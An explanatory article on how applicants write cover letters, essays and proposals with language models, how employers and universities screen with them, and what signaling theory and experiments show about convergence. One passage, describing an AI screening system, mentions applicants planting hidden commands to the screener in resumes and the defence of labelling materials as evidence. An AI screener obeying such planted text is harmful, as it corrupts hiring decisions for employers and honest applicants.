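# Writing for AI screeners: how applicants adapt in hiring, admissions and grant review, and whether their applications converge

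## How applications are written and judged when both sides use language models

People who apply for jobs, university places and research grants now often write their applications with a language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and judge text on request. The practice spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the organizations that receive these applications also use language models to summarize, score or rank them. Economists, computer scientists and education researchers have begun to study whether applications are growing more alike as a result, and whether evaluators can still tell strong candidates from weak ones by reading their applications. The answer may differ by setting, since automated screening is common in hiring, while only a few universities have disclosed using it on essays and research funders largely keep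 it out of merit review.

### From the advertisement to the shortlist

Cover letters written by chatbots are fairly predictable in style. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models job advertisements and CVs and had them write 5,500 letters of 350 to 400 words, covering fifty candidates for each of ten real jobs. All the models wrote in the same stiff, cheerful register. Their average scores on the Flesch scale, where 100 is the easiest reading, were between 6 and 21, and each model scored about 0.996 on a sentiment measure with a maximum of 1. Almost every model wrote plainer prose for candidates whose CVs fit the job closely than for those with a looser fit.

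Tailoring is how closely an application's text matches the advertisement or call. An accountant applying for a job might once have spent an evening on tailoring, which a chatbot now does in seconds.

She uploads the letter and CV to an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to collect applications and move them from stage to stage. An AI screener may then take over. This software scores, ranks or rejects applications before a person does, or instead of one. If the screener is a language model that scores a text or chooses the better of two, researchers call it an LLM judge.

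*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes how an AI screening system works. The employer first sets the job requirements, the screening rules and the list of people who may grant exceptions. The software then prepares the candidate's materials and labels them as evidence, so that the model does not treat anything in them as an instruction. This is necessary because applicants can plant commands to the screener in a resume, sometimes as hidden text that software reads but people don't see. Next, the model compares the evidence with the requirements and returns a judgment in the form the employer chose, which may be a yes or no, a grade, a number, a rubric with one line per qualification, or a comparison among candidates. The system stores this judgment, and a recruiter works from it.

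The recruiter still formally decides, but as Roy and colleagues point out, the screener has already influenced which applications get attention. Where volume is high, its recommendation is close to a decision. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor whose clients received an average of 2,404 applications per position. Its software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those. However, pymetrics scored how applicants played a set of online games and did not use letters or resumes, so rewriting them does not help with a screener of that kind.

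### Why evaluators ask for letters, essays and proposals

A transcript or a CV records what someone has done. Evaluators also want to know about motivation, judgment or the quality of an idea, so they ask for writing and treat it as a signal, meaning something an applicant submits that helps them infer a quality they cannot observe directly. In research described by the University of Colorado Boulder, admissions officers read 150-word essays from 2008 and 2009 about applicants' activities and jobs, and scored them for seven traits. One was intrinsic motivation, which the university illustrates with the sentence "Running track is so much more than a sport to me." Grant panels similarly have to judge research that has not happened yet from the plan and the applicant's record.

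The sentence about running also shows how fragile the arrangement is, since a student who doesn't love track can write it too. Application materials were informative partly because they took effort to produce. In the labor economics theory that Pagan and colleagues summarize, a good application is credible because only able workers find it worth the effort.

Economists call the threat manipulation ability, meaning how easily an applicant can make an application look better without being a better candidate. Applicants with money could always buy some of this ability. Education Week (2024) reported that college admissions coaches typically charged $60 to $349 an hour, and that one service sold essay help for $1,500 to $4,800 depending on the number of applications. A chatbot offers a rougher version of the same help for almost nothing. That could make applications less informative, or it could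 mostly give poorer applicants what richer ones already had. The outcome depends on who gains most from the new tool, a question economists make precise with signaling models.

### Alike in wording, in ideas and in outcome

Text convergence means that applications from different people become more alike. They can do so in wording, when the same phrases turn up again and again, or in ideas, when the phrases differ and the content does not. Consider two opening lines:

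- "After the flood closed our clinic, I taught myself bookkeeping so it could reopen."
- "When a storm shut the family bakery, learning to keep accounts was how I got the doors open again."

Two application letters can seem the same to a recruiter even if the only words they share are "the" and "I". A program that counts shared words would rate them as unrelated.

To catch this second kind of likeness, researchers use embedding similarity. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

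$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. The two lines above should score high.

A similarity score combines topic, tone and ideas, so letters for the same job can resemble each other just because their writers worked from the same advertisement. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, letters for the same job had similarities of 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for letters for different jobs. If average similarity on a job site rises after an AI tool arrives, better tailoring to each advertisement could therefore explain some of the increase. A convincing test of convergence compares letters for the same opening, some written with the tool and some without.

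Outcome homogenization, in which evaluators decide alike and the same people are accepted or rejected everywhere, does not require similar texts. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of applicants who applied to ten pymetrics positions got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce, even though those applicants had submitted no text for the software to compare. Near-identical letters could also lead to different decisions if the employers reading them disagree, or if they pick more or less at random because the letters no longer help them choose.

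### Writing with a model and writing for one

Applicants write with a language model when they use one to draft or revise the text, and for one when they shape the text to suit a model that will score it. In hiring the two often coincide, but each occurs without the other. A student who uses ChatGPT to tidy an essay for a college where only people read applications is writing with a model for a human reader. A job seeker who copies keywords from the advertisement into a resume by hand, expecting software to look for them, is writing for a model without using one. Career advisers recommend this. Eva Chan of Resume Genius, a resume company, told job seekers in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* that their biggest mistake is to assume a human reads the resume first, and that keywords and qualifications should be easy to spot.

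Whether applicants write for a model also depends on who they think will read their work, and they may be wrong. The admissions office of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used Project Essay Grade, a machine-learning program that scores writing, since 2019, three years before ChatGPT, according to contract documents that The Daily Tar Heel obtained and described in *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The student newspaper first reported the practice in January 2025, and many applicants and parents complained (Gecker, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, 2025). Few applicants before then can have been writing for the software.

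Application letters could grow alike because everyone drafts with the same few chatbots, or because applicants write what a screener scores highly. In the first case, an employer who returns to human readers will still receive similar letters. In the second, changing the screener should change the letters. Most of the evidence of convergence comes from settings where people still judge applications, so it concerns the first cause.

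The experiment by Pagan and colleagues falls between the two. Models wrote the letters and models scored them, but all nine evaluators scored the same set, so no letter was tailored to a particular one. This design can show what screeners favor, including self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text over equivalent text from a person or another model, but not whether applicants notice and adapt.

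### How far adoption has gone

The best figures for employers come from SHRM, an association for human-resources (HR) professionals, which surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their HR function used AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Common uses in HR include screening resumes, writing job postings and matching candidates to jobs (SHRM, 2026). Since recruiting also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, 27% is better read as an upper limit on the share that use AI for screening. AI was used in HR at 60% of extra-large organizations, compared with 33% of small ones. Large employers also tend to attract the most applicants, so the share of applications that pass through an AI tool is probably higher than the share of employers that use one.

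Companies with a commercial interest in the subject report much higher numbers. Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume (*AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*) are in the resume business, and Hirevue (*2026 Global AI in Hiring Report*, 2026) sells hiring software.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| SHRM | 1,908 HR professionals, December 2025 | 27% in recruiting |
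| Hirevue | over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide, 2026 | 43% to screen resumes |
| Resume Genius | 1,500 US hiring managers and team members, 2026 | 87% in some part of recruitment, 58% to screen resumes |
| MyPerfectResume | 1,000 US HR employees, March 2026 | 73% in hiring decisions |

Commercial interest may explain part of the spread, and the wording of the questions explains some more. The 87% includes managers who use a chatbot only to draft interview questions. Largely automated rejection appears much rarer. In a separate 2026 Resume Genius survey of 1,000 hiring managers, covered by CPA Practice Advisor, 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Bommasani and colleagues repeat a claim from earlier work that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm, but that figure covers hiring algorithms of every kind, most of them older and simpler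 than language models.

When one side uses AI, the other has a reason to use it too. Candidates find it harder to stand out, so they try tricks to get noticed, and managers use AI to cope with embellished applications. HR Dive reported that the chief executive of Greenhouse, a hiring platform, has called this an "AI doom loop".

Nobody has a count of how many universities use AI in admissions. The chair of the admission practices committee at the National Association for College Admission Counseling told Gecker that the trend was too new to gauge. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to find out how widespread AI is in admissions. For now, the available information comes from individual universities' disclosures.

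Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) gives the fullest account. Two people used to score each application essay, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Since the 2025–26 cycle, one person and one language model have scored each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differed by more than two points. The model's score can therefore trigger another reading, but the model cannot admit or reject anyone. The university made the change because it had received a record 57,622 first-year applications, each with four short essays. Its head of enrollment told Gecker that the model would save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

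UNC says on its admissions website that AI programs supply "data points" about essays and transcripts, while trained people evaluate every application. Gecker describes other universities that use AI in admissions but not to score essays. Stony Brook has tested AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. Caltech has a chatbot interview applicants on video about research projects they submit, and faculty review the interviews.

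Graduate admissions staff seem wary of letting AI judge applicants without human review. *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports a February 2025 survey of graduate admissions professionals by the testing company ETS and the professional association NAGAP. About 140 respondents rated uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). Using AI to evaluate essays and reference letters averaged 2.55, near the middle of the scale. Using it to judge an applicant's overall quality with no further human evaluation averaged 1.54. The respondents were a self-selected minority of the association's members, and the survey measured their opinions, not what their offices do.

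Research funding has the least official automation of the three settings. Funders largely bar reviewers from running proposals through language models, so grant applicants are officially still writing for a panel of scientists. It is hard to know how many reviewers use the models anyway, since those who break the rule have little reason to say so.

Figures on applicants' use of AI are weaker than those on employers' use. Pagan and colleagues cite survey evidence that a majority of job seekers use AI to prepare their materials. Education Week's estimate that about one in three applicants had used AI for help with college essays dates from July 2024. *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 US high school students by the education company EAB, found that 46% used AI tools to look for colleges, up from 26% in spring 2025. This is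 better evidence of how quickly AI use is spreading than of how many applicants use it for essays. Chuck's *Generative AI in Prehealth Applications* (2026) covers writing more directly, with a 2026 survey of applicants to health-profession programs who use AI for essay feedback, interview preparation and research on schools.

All of these numbers are self-reported, and the true rates are probably higher. Many colleges now make students certify that they have not used AI unethically in their essays, so a student who let a chatbot write one has a reason to hide it in a survey too.

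## What economic theory predicts when applications become cheap to polish

The economics of signaling starts with *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which Spence asked how an employer can learn anything from a credential that job seekers choose to acquire. He answered that a signal is informative when it takes able people less effort or money to acquire than it takes others. Spence was writing about education, but the reasoning also applies to cover letters.

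Suppose a job is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant, and a carefully tailored letter takes a strong candidate 4 units and a weak candidate 12. Only strong candidates write such letters, so the employer can tell who they are. If a chatbot cuts the effort to 1 unit for both, everyone sends a good letter and the employer learns nothing from it, which economists call pooling. If the chatbot only halves the effort, to 2 and 6, the employer can ask for a letter that takes twice the work, which brings the effort back to 4 and 12. Letters can therefore still distinguish candidates after they become easier to write, as long as they take strong candidates less effort than weak ones.

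*Performance Manipulation* (2026) models how AI can lead to pooling, where evaluations no longer distinguish workers of different ability. Pooling begins once AI capability passes a threshold, because performing well is then no harder for some workers than for others. This happens first in evaluations of routine work, so the paper proposes testing creative work, where ability still makes a difference. Pooling may not be permanent, because AI may also help people learn faster. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) documents that employers have come to value customized applications less.

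### When applicants know the rule

Computer scientists study a similar conflict under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change their own data, with some effort or expense, to get accepted. The Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original data. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread.

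The school can respond by requiring more books. Suppose it wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and any family would buy up to 40 more to win a place. If the school requires 90, it admits exactly the families it wanted, but those with 50 to 89 books must buy more to get in. Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), call such extra effort by qualified people the "cost of strategy".

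The families that buy books all end up with 90. Their homes become more alike, but the school's decisions are as good as before. Applications could likewise bunch together just above a known standard without making selection worse.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs work as they do for books, where each state has a price and moving up costs the difference. For general cost functions, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

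This model fits hiring imperfectly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the literature generally assumes people know the classifier exactly, but employers rarely publish their scoring rules. The book example also assumes that every family has the same budget. If some families could afford 10 extra books and others 500, no bar would separate the right homes from the wrong ones.

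### When some applicants are better at polishing than others

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in this way. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which is their skill at manipulation. An observer sees only the combined result. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the same action to more observers can also reduce what the existing observers learn from it. For example, applicants have more reason to polish an essay that goes to twenty colleges than an essay for one, so each college may learn less from it.

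A small calculation shows how much selection can suffer. Let an applicant's score be true quality plus a manipulation advantage, both normally distributed and unrelated to each other. Quality has a variance of 1. If the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{advantage})}=\frac{1}{1+0.25}=0.8.$$

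An employer that shortlists the top tenth of applicants by score gets candidates whose quality averages about 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.75 under perfect information. If some applicants learn to use AI well and others don't, so that the standard deviation of the advantage rises to 2, the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality falls to 0.2. The average quality of the shortlist then falls to about 0.78 standard deviations above the mean. If AI instead adds the same number of points to every score, the ranking doesn't change and the employer shortlists the same candidates.

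The same loss can arise in the opposite way. Suppose AI help lifts weak writers close to the level of strong ones, so that differences in quality show up in the text at a quarter of their former size. Quality then contributes a variance of only 0.0625, while random noise, such as the reader's mood, still contributes 0.25. Quality's share of the total variance is 0.0625/0.3125, or 0.2 again.

| | Before AI | Manipulation advantages spread out | Quality differences shrink |
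|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.12 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| Share of variance due to quality | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean quality of the top tenth | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The letters in one of these two applicant pools range from clumsy to dazzling, while those in the other are hard to tell apart. Yet the shortlists are equally poor. Convergence is therefore distinct from loss of information, and a researcher who measures only how similar applications have become cannot tell whether they still help an evaluator choose.

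### How much weight a polished application deserves

An evaluator who knows that applicants game the score can give it less weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), Frankel and Kartik work out how much less. An applicant with natural action $\eta$ and gaming ability $\gamma$ submits

$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight the evaluator puts on the application and $m$ is how easy manipulation is in general. More weight therefore brings more inflation.

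If $m$ and both variances equal 1 and gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action, an evaluator who has only seen honest applications would choose a weight of 1. Applicants respond by inflating, so the evaluator re-estimates and lowers the weight, applicants inflate less, and so on until the weight settles at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that the evaluator does better by committing in advance to a lower weight, here 0.59. Applicants then inflate less, which makes their applications more informative, and this gain outweighs the loss from giving them too little weight.

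If the evaluator also corrects for average inflation, the mean squared error in this case is $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4$. The error is 1.00 with the naive weight, 0.32 with the weight of 0.68 and 0.29 with the optimal weight. Ignoring applications also gives 1.00. Most of the improvement comes from noticing the manipulation, and commitment adds a little more. Commitment can add much more when people with a high natural action tend to have low gaming ability.

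The commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, the evaluator's own data would support a weight of 0.74, so the evaluator is constantly tempted to trust the applications more. Competition makes this worse, because a single small employer has little influence on how people write their letters. If it underweights them, it loses information and the letters become no more honest. Frankel and Kartik therefore interpret 0.68 as the weight a competitive market would produce, and the lower weight as a case for government intervention or as the direction collusion might take. The advice to underweight applications suits an evaluator with market power better than an ordinary firm.

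The optimal weight on the application goes to zero as applicants' gaming ability varies more, relative to the variation in what they would submit without gaming. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, in which each extra point on the application counts the same, so a more complex rule might do better.

### Falling back on the record

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, a paper from October, allow for any rule at all, including rules that hire partly by lottery. An employer fills a fixed share of positions. It sees each applicant's record, such as credentials and work history. It does not see hidden quality $x$ or manipulation ability $\theta$. Each applicant submits a report $r$ about hidden quality, which stands for something like a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Reporting up to one's true quality is free, and exaggerating costs

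$$c\!\left(\frac{r-x}{\theta}\right),$$

where $c$ rises ever more steeply. A job is worth 1 to the applicant, so nobody spends more than that. The employer announces its rule first, and applicants choose their reports in response. Qian and Yu judge rules by the value of the hires minus what applicants spend on exaggeration.

Two applicants can have the same record even though one has higher hidden quality and the other is better at manipulation. If the employer offers a better chance of a job for a stronger report, the skilled manipulator can pursue that better chance too. Qian and Yu prove that the higher-quality applicant's chance of being hired can exceed the other's by at most $c(d/g)$, where $d$ is the gap in quality and $g$ is the gap in manipulation ability. With $c(u)=u^2$ and a quality gap of 1, the difference is at most 25 percentage points when the ability gap is 2, and at most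 1 point when it is 10.

As manipulation ability varies more widely, the gaps in ability between applicants with the same record become large almost everywhere. Reports then add almost nothing, and the best rule hires nearly the same people as a ranking on the record alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse". It happens because the gaps grow, so the theorem does not apply if AI raises everyone's ability from between 1 and 2 to between 100 and 101, since the gaps are then no larger than before.

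Even where the theorem applies, it describes a limit, and Qian and Yu show that for some distributions of ability the approach to it is extremely slow. So an employer can't infer from the theorem that letters are already useless.

Before the limit is reached, they propose a dual-track rule. The employer hires applicants with strong records directly, without a report. Some applicants whose records fall below the usual cutoff may submit a report, and those who meet a very high standard are hired. To make room for them, the employer slightly raises the cutoff for direct hiring.

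The second track depends on a limit to how well anyone with a given record can manipulate. Suppose the maximum ability is 10, the job is worth 1, and the employer requires a report of 10.6. Exaggerating costs $c(u)=u^2$, where $u$ is the amount of exaggeration divided by the applicant's ability. An applicant with hidden quality 0.9 and ability 9.8 must exaggerate by 9.7, at a cost of about 0.98, which is just worth it. An applicant with quality 0.5 stays out because the cost would be about 1.02 even with the maximum ability, and so does one with quality 0.9 and ability 9, whose cost would be about 1.16. The track therefore selects applicants who are both good and close to the maximum ability at polishing, and their cost is almost the full value of the job.

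The track's contribution is also small. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on the record alone yields 11/8, and reports add roughly 5/512 divided by the spread in manipulation ability. They prove that no other rule does noticeably better when the spread is large. The result is mainly useful as a limit on what any employer can expect to gain from reports in such a market.

Applicants' effort is not an expense for a private employer. Qian and Yu model a market where AI improves everyone's ability to manipulate a report much faster than it widens the differences in that ability. The employer hires on applicants' records but still requires a report, and it raises the standard for the report as the tools improve. Everyone with a good enough record meets that standard, so the employer hires the same people it would have hired anyway, while their combined effort approaches the full value of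 the jobs to them. Since the employer gains nothing by dropping the requirement, it may well keep it. A firm that no longer learns anything from cover letters could spare its applicants the work by not asking for them.

### Applicants without much of a record

Selecting applicants on their record puts people with little experience at a disadvantage. *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari and colleagues, 2026), which Qian and Yu describe as the closest work to their own, models a firm that weighs experience together with noisy application materials and for which evaluating a candidate properly is costly. As AI makes the materials less informative, the firm relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good matches.

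Suppose an employer interviews only candidates who have at least a 30% chance of being a good match. Before reading the cover letter, the employer puts that chance at 40% for experienced applicants and 15% for inexperienced ones. If strong letters are four times as common among good matches as among bad ones, a strong letter raises an inexperienced applicant's chance to 41%, which is enough for an interview. If AI reduces that ratio to 1.5, the same letter raises it only to 21%. Experienced applicants get an interview even if the letter carries no information.

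Ashlagi and colleagues propose adding a relatively cheap assessment between the application and the full evaluation, which gives inexperienced applicants another way to show their quality. In the example above, if good matches pass a short test three times as often as bad ones, passing it would raise the applicant's chance of being a good match from 21% to 44%. This helps only if the test is hard to game with AI. The dual-track rule needs no additional assessment, but it reaches fewer people, and only those who are excellent at manipulation.

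### Is skill at polishing unrelated to skill at the job?

Qian and Yu assume that among applicants with the same record, manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality. Their example is surgeons, whose skill at polishing a resume with AI need not reflect their ability to operate. The assumption is less convincing for copywriters or programmers, who may use the same tools at work. Employers may even want to select for skill with AI in these jobs. Frankel and Kartik advise evaluators to underweight applications, but find that this advice can reverse if the evaluator cares enough about gaming ability itself.

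The result in the numerical example depends heavily on the assumption that manipulation advantage is uncorrelated with quality. Under that assumption, when the advantage has a standard deviation of 2, the top tenth by score have a mean quality of 0.78. If the correlation is 0.5, the mean rises to about 1.33, because good candidates also tend to be good at polishing. If it is −0.5, the mean drops to zero, and selecting by score is no better than choosing at random. With a still more negative correlation, high scorers would tend to be the weaker candidates.

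Qian and Yu cite evidence suggesting that AI helps less able writers and lower-quality applicants most. In the second version of the example, help likewise decreases as quality rises, which shrinks quality differences. They note that the studies do not test their assumption directly, because none compares applicants with the same record. A positive correlation between quality and help is also plausible in some settings. Frankel and Kartik expect one for college entrance tests, because students from better-off families get both better schooling and better access to test preparation.

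In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to generative AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on whether it improves the signals of experts or nonexperts more. AI could make applications more informative if experts know better what to ask a chatbot for and which of its suggestions to reject. Theory alone can't determine which effect is larger, so the paper also reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing.

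### Unequal access to good models

An applicant's ability to manipulate a screener may also depend on what they can pay for. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies two groups of equally qualified applicants with access to different language models. The researchers first had several models improve 50 qualified and 50 unqualified resumes, then scored them against real job advertisements with an open-source program. Newer and more expensive models raised the scores more. For a product manager job at DoorDash, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised unqualified resumes to the scores of unedited qualified ones. The newer models also made the resumes more similar to each other, as measured by embeddings. The prompt didn't mention any particular job, so this increase in similarity is evidence about writing with a model, even though a program did the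 scoring.

When Cohen and colleagues ran a resume through the same model a second time, little changed. Their remedy builds on this by having the employer rewrite every resume with its own model, score both versions and keep the higher score. Applicants who have already used a good model gain little from the extra rewrite, while those who haven't may gain a lot. The employer doesn't need an AI-text detector because it treats all resumes the same way.

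Suppose two equally qualified applicants have original resumes that fall short of the bar. The first applicant's model gets a resume over the bar 50% of the time, the second's does so 20% of the time, and the employer's 40%. With two tickets, an applicant fails only if both their own rewrite and the employer's fail. For the first applicant, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the chance of passing is 70%. For the second it is 52%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero if the employer keeps rewriting with a model at least as good as the best one applicants have.

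These guarantees hold only under strong conditions. The model assumes that the employer wants no unqualified applicant to pass, and the guarantee for two tickets holds only if the same bar still keeps all of them out when everyone has a second ticket. The model also sets no limit on how many applicants can pass. An employer with ten interview slots would have to raise the bar as more people cleared it, and the proof does not cover that case.

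Cohen and colleagues tested the two-ticket scheme on 520 resumes from designers and project managers, with half the applicants randomly assigned GPT-4o. When the other half had no model, the scheme cut the gap in acceptance rates between qualified applicants in the two groups from 10 percentage points to 5 for the project manager job, and from 27 to 1 for the design job. It also raised the share of qualified applicants who passed from 11% to 14% for the project manager job and from 22% to 38% for the design job, though most still failed to meet the strict bar. The screening program scored resumes by their word overlap with the job advertisement, and a language model acting as judge could respond differently to rewriting.

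When the less privileged half used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI then offered for free, the gap was only 4 points for one job and zero for the other before the employer did anything. Unequal access therefore matters most when free models are far behind paid ones, and that difference changes with each new release. Unequal knowledge of which model to use, and how to use it, may last longer.

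## Randomized experiments with applicants and recruiters

Experiments can test two questions that theory leaves open: whether applicants present themselves differently to a machine, and whether AI mainly helps strong candidates or weak ones. When researchers randomly choose who is told about an AI screener or who may use ChatGPT, the groups differ at first only by chance, so a clear difference afterwards comes from the treatment.

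### How people present themselves to a machine

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on writing for a machine, from twelve studies with 13,342 participants. The researchers told some people that an AI or an algorithm would assess them and others that a person would. Those who expected a machine described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

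In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, agreement with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" averaged 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one. For statements such as "I would go by what felt good to me", the averages were 4.20 with the AI and 4.82 with the human. Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in a larger study whose sample matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The effect was stronger among younger people but did not detectably vary with knowledge of AI.

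Participants had nothing at stake in the imaginary applications, so the researchers also offered a real prize, a place in an exclusive pool of research participants. To compete for it, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, which is a small effect.

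Researchers found a similar shift in a pilot with 278 applicants for an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork. This evidence is weaker because they could not guarantee random assignment. They also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which invites a strategic answer.

People seem to adapt because of what they believe machines value. In the college study, participants expected the AI to emphasize analytical qualities more than a human would (5.79 against 4.19). Two later experiments changed this belief before the ranking task. When participants wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When they wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed, and they described themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human assessor did. An employer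 could therefore change how applicants present themselves by rewording its disclosure notice, without changing the screener.

Many organizations say AI helps with screening but a person decides. Goergen and colleagues also tested this arrangement, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. The median was 18 for AI alone, 19 for AI followed by a human, and 20 for a human alone.

People also tailor their answers to human assessors. In one study, people who described themselves without being assessed had an average analytical score of 5.42. The average was 5.60 for those assessed by a human and 5.85 for those assessed by an AI, so the increase was more than twice as large with the AI. In exploratory comparisons, people assessed by an AI also gave themselves lower scores for creativity, risk-taking, effort, and attention to ethical and social concerns.

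These shifts could change who gets selected. If an employer had required an analytical score above 6, 27% of participants would have passed only with an AI assessor. This figure probably overstates the effect on real hiring. Employers usually have a fixed number of places and choose the highest-ranked applicants, and the ranking stays the same if everyone's score rises equally. Some people would also cross a cutoff from one day to the next even with the same assessor.

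*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), a Harvard Business Review article about the research, suggests that candidates become "potentially more homogeneous". The experiments do not establish this, because they compare averages. A group can move toward the analytical end of a scale while its members remain as different as before. The experiments also relied on scales and rankings that participants filled in, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in the text of a cover letter.

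Four further studies by the same team, with 1,424 participants, produced effects between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations. A separate field experiment, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, measured whether jobseekers took part at all. Among 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching than when they expected a human or heard nothing about it. Applications from before and after an employer announces an AI screener may therefore come from different kinds of people.

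### Better letters but no more interviews

In the remaining experiments, people wrote with a model for human readers. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in February 2026, reports an experiment with 137 students at two Dutch universities. In spring 2024 the students had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5 after a ten-minute lesson on writing prompts. The others watched a guide to LinkedIn and worked on computers that blocked chatbots. Two recruiters from the relevant firm graded each letter without knowing about the two groups, and the best three letters won prizes of up to 500 euros.

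Access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The introduction and the closing improved most. However, recruiters' interest in interviewing a candidate depended mainly on the motivation section and the letter's clarity, and neither improved significantly. Access to ChatGPT had no detectable effect on the chance of an interview.

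In 73% of the conversations, students asked for text for the motivation section, but a chatbot has no access to a particular student's reasons for wanting to work at Philips. Clarity did not improve either, because although ChatGPT cut errors from about 12 per letter to fewer than 8, it also used longer words, and the average reading-ease score fell from 36 to about 32.

This explanation is plausible, but 137 students are too few to confirm it. The estimated gain for the motivation section was 0.15 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that easily includes the 0.28 gain for the closing. The interview result is just as imprecise. Given the reported standard error, access to ChatGPT could have cut the odds of a high interview rating by more than half or more than doubled them.

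The worst letters improved most. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations at the 10th percentile of grades and shrank toward the top. This resembles the case in which AI help shrinks the visible differences in quality. The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so their data show that bad letters became less common, but not that weaker candidates gained most. They make that inference in a model of the job market, where the estimated loss from worse matching is up to 0.8%.

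### When recruiters know who used ChatGPT

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters each grade five letters drawn from a set of twelve, half of which were written with ChatGPT. One group of recruiters was told nothing about AI. Another was told that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, and tried to guess which ones. The third group saw a label on every letter.

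The guesses were right 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. Recruiters already believed that 61% of applicants use language models, which may be why a general warning had little effect on their grades overall. The labels did not change overall grades significantly either. Differences appeared among the best third of the letters, where the researchers conclude that recruiters reward good writing if they know a person wrote it without AI.

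The figures only partly support this. Recruiters who were told nothing about AI graded the ChatGPT letters in this top third 0.48 standard deviations below the others. With labels, the gap was nearly the same, at 0.44. It was smaller, at 0.28, among recruiters told only that some letters involved ChatGPT, mostly because they gave the unassisted letters lower grades. Perhaps good writers lose some credit when recruiters vaguely suspect AI, and a label restores it. But this is uncertain, because the top third had only four letters, two of each kind, and the gap may reflect something particular about them.

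### Resume help that raised hiring

An older experiment found that help with writing did get people hired. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, studied a large online labor market in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The platform gave a random half of 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that underlined errors and clumsy phrases in their profiles, which serve as resumes on the site. The tool might suggest "Tiny rooms" in place of "Rooms that are tiny", but it could not write the profile.

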